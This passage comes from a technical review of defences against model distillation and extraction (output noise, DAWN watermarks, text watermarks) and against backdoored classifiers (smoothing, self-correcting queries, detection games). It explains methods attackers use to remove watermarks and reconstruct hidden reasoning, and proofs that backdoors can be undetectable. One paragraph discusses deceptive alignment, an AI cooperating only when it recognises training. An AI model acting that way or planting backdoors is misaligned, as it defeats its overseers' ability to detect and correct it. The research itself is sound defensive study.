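Changing the top label is a poor way to harm a student. When a wrong class narrowly overtakes the right one, an honest user gets a wrong answer, but the student is still trained on two nearly equal probabilities. At λ = 0.5 on CIFAR-100, the unbounded defence lowered the student's accuracy by 5.9 points. Changes that the bound would have allowed accounted for 2.8 of those points. Flipped labels accounted for the other 3.1, but they lowered the teacher's accuracy by 12.2 points.

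### Attackers who ignore the probabilities

The main objection to this defence, shown in the last row of the table, is that an attacker can keep only the top label from each answer and train a student as good as one trained on undefended probabilities. Ullah and Khojasteh conclude that their defence reverses the incentive to copy probabilities, but there was hardly any such incentive in these tests even without the defence, because the teachers were so confident that their probability vectors contained little information beyond the label.

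Probabilities help an attacker more when the service softens them. Dividing the teacher's logits by 4 improved the undefended student by 4.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.6 on Tiny-ImageNet. A provider that serves softened probabilities would benefit more from the defence, although the attacker could still train on the labels instead.

The tests also favoured the provider because the proxy always had the same architecture as the student. No attacker in the tests tried to estimate the penalty and subtract it, a problem that Ullah and Khojasteh leave to future work.

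The base version is deterministic. Only the relaxed version is random, using a seeded draw for each input to decide whether the bound applies. When the service skipped the bound on 10% of CIFAR-100 inputs, the accuracy of a student trained on labels fell from 47.0% to 38.5%, while the teacher lost 6.4 points. On CIFAR-10, the student lost 8.5 points and the teacher 7.9. The relaxed version hurts an attacker who uses only labels, but honest users lose almost as much accuracy.

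### Language models and commercial services

A language model works like a classifier whose classes are tokens, the words and word fragments in its vocabulary. It repeatedly computes a probability for every token and draws the next one. Savani and colleagues add their penalty before the draw, so that a student trained on the text learns badly. Their teacher could still solve about 70% of maths problems, while training on its text left the student worse than before. When they instead made the teacher's choices more random, they had to let its accuracy fall to 20% to get the same effect. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) reports that the student loses about 40% of its accuracy when the teacher loses 20%.

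These tests measured the student immediately after distillation. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026) continued training the student by rewarding correct answers. When the penalties cut the teacher's accuracy by a relative 10% or 30%, students that had learned from the altered text did almost as well after this extra training as one that had learned from normal text, and better than one that had skipped distillation. The damage lasted only when the teacher had lost 86% of its accuracy.

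Javaheri and colleagues consider antidistillation impractical to deploy because a provider would probably not accept even a 10% loss. The per-input bound does not solve this problem for text. If the model always picks the most likely token, a bound that preserves that token leaves the text unchanged, so a student trained on the text learns just as well as before.

According to the same paper, the commercial GPT, Claude and Gemini models protect their reasoning by returning only a summary, which hides information but does not add noise to scores. In the paper's experiments, a weak model expanded the summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6 back into full reasoning. For Claude and GPT, another attack had also extracted the real hidden reasoning. Students trained on either version performed similarly after reinforcement learning. The students had at most 3 billion parameters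 and the tasks were all mathematical, so the result may not hold for larger copies or other tasks.

### Keyed errors as ownership marks

A provider that cannot prevent copying may still be able to prove that it happened. *DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) returns wrong labels for a few secretly chosen queries. A student model trained on these answers memorizes the wrong labels, which act as a watermark.

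1. For each input, the service computes HMAC-SHA256 under a secret key and splits the 256-bit output into two halves.
2. If the first half, read as a fraction between 0 and 1, is below a chosen rate r, the service marks the query.
3. For a marked query, the second half determines a shuffle of the highest class probabilities, which produces a wrong label.
4. The service records the marked inputs and wrong labels for each client, and publishes a hash of each record to prove its date.
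5. To test a suspected copy, a trusted judge submits a client's marked inputs and counts how many of the wrong labels the copy returns.

This is keyed noise, but its δ is not small, since it can change even the most confident label. The rate r can be very low. For a ten-class service facing an attacker who needs 100,000 queries, 109 marks are enough, so about 0.1% of the answers honest users receive are wrong.

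If an unrelated model matches each wrong label with probability 1/10, it has about a 2 × 10⁻²⁶ chance of matching at least 55 of the 109 wrong labels. The provider can therefore check the marks of a million clients with almost no risk of a false accusation. In six tests with two extraction attacks, the copies returned 71% to 100% of the wrong labels, well above the 50% needed. Five of the six copies were about as accurate as copies of an unmarked service.

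Attackers have several ways to remove the marks:

- **Comparing neighbours.** An attacker can query slightly altered versions of an input and discard it if the labels disagree. Szyller and colleagues counter this by computing the HMAC from a coarse version of the network's internal features, which kept at least 85% of the marks in place under small changes to MNIST digits. They left this protection out of their main detection tests. *DynaMarks* (2022) lists such neighbour queries as an unsolved weakness of DAWN.
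- **Training differently.** Randomly switching off half of a small network's units during training reduced the share of wrong labels it returned from 73% to 25% on CIFAR-10, with accuracy almost unchanged at 75%. Szyller and colleagues suggest accepting a match of only 20% in such cases. With the 250 marks in that test, an unrelated model would pass about twice in a million trials, which is too often for a provider with a million clients.
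- **Copying the copy.** Training a second model on the first copy's answers, or training the first one further on clean data, can remove the marks without losing accuracy. Both methods need plenty of natural data, which many attackers lack.

The test also requires access to the copy, so DAWN cannot detect one that the attacker keeps private. According to *DynaMarks*, DAWN works only when the original runs on a server that the owner trusts, which rules out classifiers installed on customers' devices.

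### Keyed terms in generated text

A common watermark for language models has the form R(f') with keyed noise. Before each token, the program applies a pseudorandom function to the secret key and the previous token, and uses the output to label half of the vocabulary "green". It then adds δ to the logit of every green token, so g is 1 for green tokens and 0 for the rest.

The effect depends on the margin. If a green token and another token are equally likely, δ = 2 raises the green token's share from 50% to 88%. If the model assigns 99.9% probability to a non-green token, the same δ lowers that only to about 99.3%. Predictable passages, such as quotations and standard code, therefore carry little of the watermark.

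Anyone with the key can recompute which tokens were green without running the model. Unmarked text of T tokens contains about T/2 green ones, with a standard deviation of √T/2. The detector therefore computes

z = (number of green tokens − T/2) / (√T/2).

If 140 of 200 tokens are green, z is 5.7, which happens by chance about once in 130 million texts.

Rephrasing weakens the mark because it changes which token follows which. If only a quarter of the 200 tokens still follow the same token, the expected count falls from 140 to 110 and z to 1.4, a level that about 8% of unmarked texts reach. Javaheri and colleagues also note that subtle patterns in generated text often break when someone rephrases it. The count identifies only the text itself, so to show that someone trained a copy on that text, the provider has to find the same excess of green tokens in the copy's output.

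## Adding noise to a classifier that may contain a backdoor

So far, f' has been a classifier that was built honestly and makes ordinary mistakes. But many organisations get their classifiers from outside suppliers, and a dishonest supplier can build in a backdoor. The classifier then works normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer the supplier chose on inputs that contain a hidden trigger. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a tax office that buys a program to pick out suspicious tax returns. The program is 90% accurate, but it passes a fraudulent return if the taxpayer spells the address in a particular way, and the supplier sells that spelling to tax evaders.

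Ordinary accuracy tests miss a backdoor because its triggers almost never occur by chance. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that a supplier can plant backdoors that no efficient test detects. For some kinds of classifier, this holds even if the tester sees every parameter and all the training data. Buyers therefore need defences that work without finding the backdoor. Or Zamir, who worked on the proof, compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see.

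### Why output noise leaves the trigger working

As with adversarial examples, output noise cannot correct a label when the score is on the wrong side of the threshold by more than δ. If a trigger lowers a spam email's score from 0.30 to −0.80, a classifier with noise of δ = 0.1 always lets the email through. The supplier can design the trigger to produce a score far from the threshold.

Raising δ doesn't solve the problem. With δ = 1, the filter would catch the triggered email in 10% of draws but miss the same email without the trigger in 35%.

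Output noise fails because R(f') still evaluates f' on the input that carries the trigger. Other defences instead evaluate f' on other, randomly chosen inputs and combine the answers.

### Averaging over noisy inputs

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analyse a defence that replaces f'(x) with its average over Gaussian noise on the input:

s(x) = E[f'(x + η)],

where η has standard deviation σ in every coordinate. This is a form of randomized smoothing that averages scores instead of counting labels. If the scores of f' lie between −1 and 1, then for any two inputs x and x′

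|s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − x′‖.

The bound holds however the supplier built f', because s(x) and s(x′) are averages of f' over Gaussian distributions centred at x and x′. If the trigger shifts the input by a distance much smaller than σ, the two distributions almost coincide, and f' can make the averages differ only through the small part where they do not overlap.

The published proof wrongly bounds ‖u + v‖² − ‖u‖² by ‖v‖², omitting the term 2u·v. The theorem is still true, and computing the overlap of the two clouds directly improves the constant from e√2 ≈ 3.84 to √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. With the better constant, a trigger of length σ/10 changes the averaged score by at most 0.08, so adding it to an input with an averaged score of 0.30 leaves a score of at least 0.22.

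The number of noisy copies the program uses to estimate s(x) does not depend on the size of the input. With 99% probability, about 1,060 copies give the average to within 0.1, and about 106,000 give it to within 0.01.

A classifier that always returns the same score would also satisfy the bound, so accuracy needs a separate guarantee. To guarantee accuracy, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues assume that the true score changes by at most L per unit of distance and that inputs are spread evenly over some region. Averaging then raises the mean error by at most 2Lσ√n, where n is the number of values in the input. The bound includes √n because a typical noise vector has length σ√n, and the true score can change by up to Lσ√n over that distance.

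Combining the two bounds shows that the guarantee on added error is useful only if the true score is extremely flat. To keep a trigger of length t from changing the score by more than c, σ must be about 0.8t/c, and the guaranteed limit on the added error becomes 1.6 · Lt · √n/c. For a photograph with 150,528 values and c = 0.25, this limit is about 2,500 times Lt, where Lt is the most that the true score can change over the length of the trigger.

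The actual loss of accuracy may be much smaller, and the buyer can measure it on trusted labelled data. Cohen and colleagues' experiments with smoothing are encouraging, but they trained their networks on noisy images, which an untrusted supplier may not have done.

A supplier can defeat this defence by using a trigger much larger than σ. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues stress that the buyer must know roughly how large the trigger is, and that covering a large one may take so much noise that the classifier becomes useless. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that the supplier can also make f' wrong on the entire neighbourhood of a chosen input. The average is then wrong as well, while overall accuracy hardly changes because the neighbourhood contains a tiny share of all inputs.

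### Correcting a function over bits

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoid this second weakness by querying random points from the whole input space. The idea comes from 1980s work on programs that correct their own errors. *Backdoors in ML*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Vafa, Alam and Saalmann, 2026), illustrates it with a calculator that gets a few sums wrong. To find x + y, the user picks a random number r, computes (x + r) + (y − r) on the calculator, repeats this with new values of r, and takes the most frequent answer.

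The simplest case for a classifier is a linear function over bits. Such a function adds up some fixed selection of the input bits and returns 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd. Write + for addition of bits without carrying, so that 1 + 1 = 0. Then every linear function f satisfies

f(x) = f(x + r) + f(r)

for every string r, because r appears twice on the right and cancels. Suppose the supplied classifier f' equals f except on a share κ of all inputs, which the supplier chose. To classify x:

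1. Draw a uniformly random string r.
2. Query f' at r and at x + r.
3. Add the two answers.
4. Repeat with new strings and return the majority result.

For example, let f add the first, third and fourth of four bits modulo 2. Then f(1011) = 1, but the supplier has changed f'(1011) to 0. With r = 0110, the program queries 0110 and 1101. The answers are 1 and 0, which add up to the correct value, 1.

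The string r is uniformly random, and so is x + r, because adding a fixed x only rearranges the strings. Each query therefore hits a corrupted input with probability κ. The probability that at least one of the two queries hits a corrupted input is at most 2κ, so one round is right with probability at least 1 − 2κ. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) states this correction as a theorem that holds for every x, including any input the supplier has targeted. If κ is 1%, one round is wrong at most 2% of the time, and a majority of five rounds is wrong less than 0.01% of the time.

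The method works when κ is below one quarter. No method can work at one quarter or above, because two different linear functions disagree on exactly half of inputs, so a classifier can disagree with each of them on a quarter of inputs.

The buyer can also check from queries alone that f' is close to some linear function, by testing whether f'(x) + f'(y) = f'(x + y) for random pairs. *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) proves that if f' passes this test often enough, the majority-corrected function is exactly linear. The buyer can then use a few trusted labels to check whether it is the right one.

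The strings r must be unpredictable. If the program reused a fixed list, a supplier who knew the list could corrupt the few points x + r queried for a chosen x. An attacker who learned the list later could look for an x whose queries land on corrupted inputs.

### Scores that are real numbers

Most classifiers take real numbers, for which this trick fails. If the inputs fill a bounded region and u is a random point in it, then x − u is not uniformly distributed and may lie outside the region. For a score that is close to linear, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead draw two random points on a line with x:

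1. Draw a uniformly random point in the region, and draw a line from x through it to the region's edge.
2. Choose a second point on this line, with probability density proportional to rⁿ⁻¹ at distance r from x. This makes the second point uniformly distributed over the region too.
3. Query f' at both points, and extend the straight line through the two scores back to x.
4. Repeat, discard pairs of points that are too close together, and return the median.

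The number of queries does not depend on n, and the method tolerates corruption of up to 1% of inputs, but it magnifies small errors. In many dimensions, nearly all of a region's volume lies close to its edge, so the two points are usually far from x and close to each other. If their distances from x are 0.99 and 0.97, step 3 multiplies errors in the scores by about 50. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the theorem guarantees a score within 0.1 of the true one only if f' is accurate to within 0.0000016 on nearly all images. A refined version reduces the growth of errors from about n to about n^0.9 if the natural noise in the labels is harmless.

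If the score is a polynomial of degree d, the program queries d + 1 points on a line and fits a polynomial through the answers. This can multiply errors by a factor of order (nd²)ᵈ, but errors do not grow if the arithmetic is exact and over a finite set of numbers. Vafa and colleagues show that in the exact case, one round succeeds with probability at least 2/3 if the supplier has corrupted at most 1 in 3(d + 1) inputs.

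Another method repairs the whole classifier at once. Every function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities, which record whether a selection of bits contains an odd number of ones. If all the nonzero weights are large, the buyer can use queries to find the parities that have them, then estimate the weights from trusted data. Shallow decision trees have this property. But for trees of depth 10 over 1,024 bits, the proof requires f' to be wrong on at most about one input in 38 million.

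All these methods require knowing what kind of function the true labels follow. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that when the labels have no structure, queries to f' help no more than a similar number of trusted labelled examples, so the buyer might as well train a new classifier. Nobody has found a suitable structure in photographs or emails. Vafa and colleagues list as an open question whether natural language has one.

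### A game between attacker and defender

A buyer who cannot correct a suspicious answer may still be able to flag it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class of functions.
2. Chance draws a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a share κ of inputs overall.
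4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with x*. The defender sees the full description of the function and must say which pair it is.

It matters that the attacker chooses f before learning x*. Suppose each function in the class returns 1 on a single input and 0 elsewhere. If the attacker knew x* first, they could choose an f that returns 1 at x* and an f* that returns 1 at another random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function with a single 1 at a random place and an input on which it returns 0, and could only guess whether the function had a backdoor.

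The success of a defender with unlimited computing time depends on the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers on n features, it is n + 1. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best defender fails with a probability proportional to κ times the VC dimension, up to a maximum of one half. Detection is therefore reliable only if κ is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

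To reach this limit, the defender draws a small random sample, labels it with the suspect function, and uses it to predict the correct label of the given input. A sample of about 1/(5κ) inputs has at least a 4/5 chance of containing no corrupted inputs. The defender repeats this with new samples and raises the alarm if most predictions disagree with the function's label for the given input. The constants in the proof give a failure probability of at most about 15 · κ · VC. For a linear classifier of CIFAR-10 images, keeping this bound below 1% requires κ to be below one in 4.6 million.

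No defender can do much better. If a class can label some set of inputs in every possible way, the attacker can restrict the distribution to that set and change one label. The changed classifier is as normal a member of the class as the original.

The predictor in this proof takes exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class, the defender can use it instead, which makes the defence efficient provided κ is small enough. For a failure probability of 1%, the proof requires training about 920 models.

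Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the label. A uniformly random input reaches a given leaf at depth k with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so random inputs seldom reach deep leaves. A change that affects very few inputs must therefore involve a deep leaf in either the original tree or the altered one. For trees with up to 1,000 leaves and κ = 10⁻¹⁰, a defender who flags every input that ends at depth 17 or more is wrong less than 1% of the time. The check takes only one evaluation of the tree.

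### A change that no efficient defender can see

Christiano and colleagues prove that if the class contains all programs of polynomial size, no efficient defender does noticeably better than random guessing. The proof assumes that one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Such obfuscation rewrites programs so that no efficient observer can tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs that behave identically.

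The proof concerns a classifier whose labels come from a pseudorandom function. The altered classifier can differ from the original at a single input, x*. An efficient defender can learn nothing useful about the correct label at x* from the labels on other inputs, so learning and voting fails. Reading the code does not help either, because the obfuscation hides whether the program treats x* differently. The proof also covers defenders who use randomness, so adding an efficiently computable random term does not get around the limit.

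This is a worst-case result about a very broad class, and it leaves open whether defence is possible for narrower classes. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, but they consider it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in an informal sense. The theorem doesn't contradict the corrections by correlated queries, because those assume that the true labels have a known structure, which pseudorandom labels lack.

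Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as a model of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system cooperates only when it recognises that it is in training. They note that the comparison is imperfect because the inputs that trigger the bad behaviour may not be random. They find defences based on learning unsatisfying, since a similar learning process would have produced the deceptive system. They hope instead for defences that examine how a classifier computes its answer, as the defence for decision trees does.

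### Little testing so far

The evidence for these defences is almost entirely proofs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary and leave practical applications to future work. In April 2026, Vafa and colleagues still listed as open questions how well such methods work in practice and whether a buyer could combine input noise with correlated queries.

In September 2026, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built one of the backdoors from the 2022 paper, in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, but did not evaluate the input-noise defence against it or test whether the backdoor survives further training. Their classifiers had at most 128 inputs, and they caution that results at this size do not show that the backdoor is cryptographically hidden. As a natural next step, they suggest adding the input noise and measuring how often the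 trigger still changes the label. For a buyer, the test would also have to measure how much the noise reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs.
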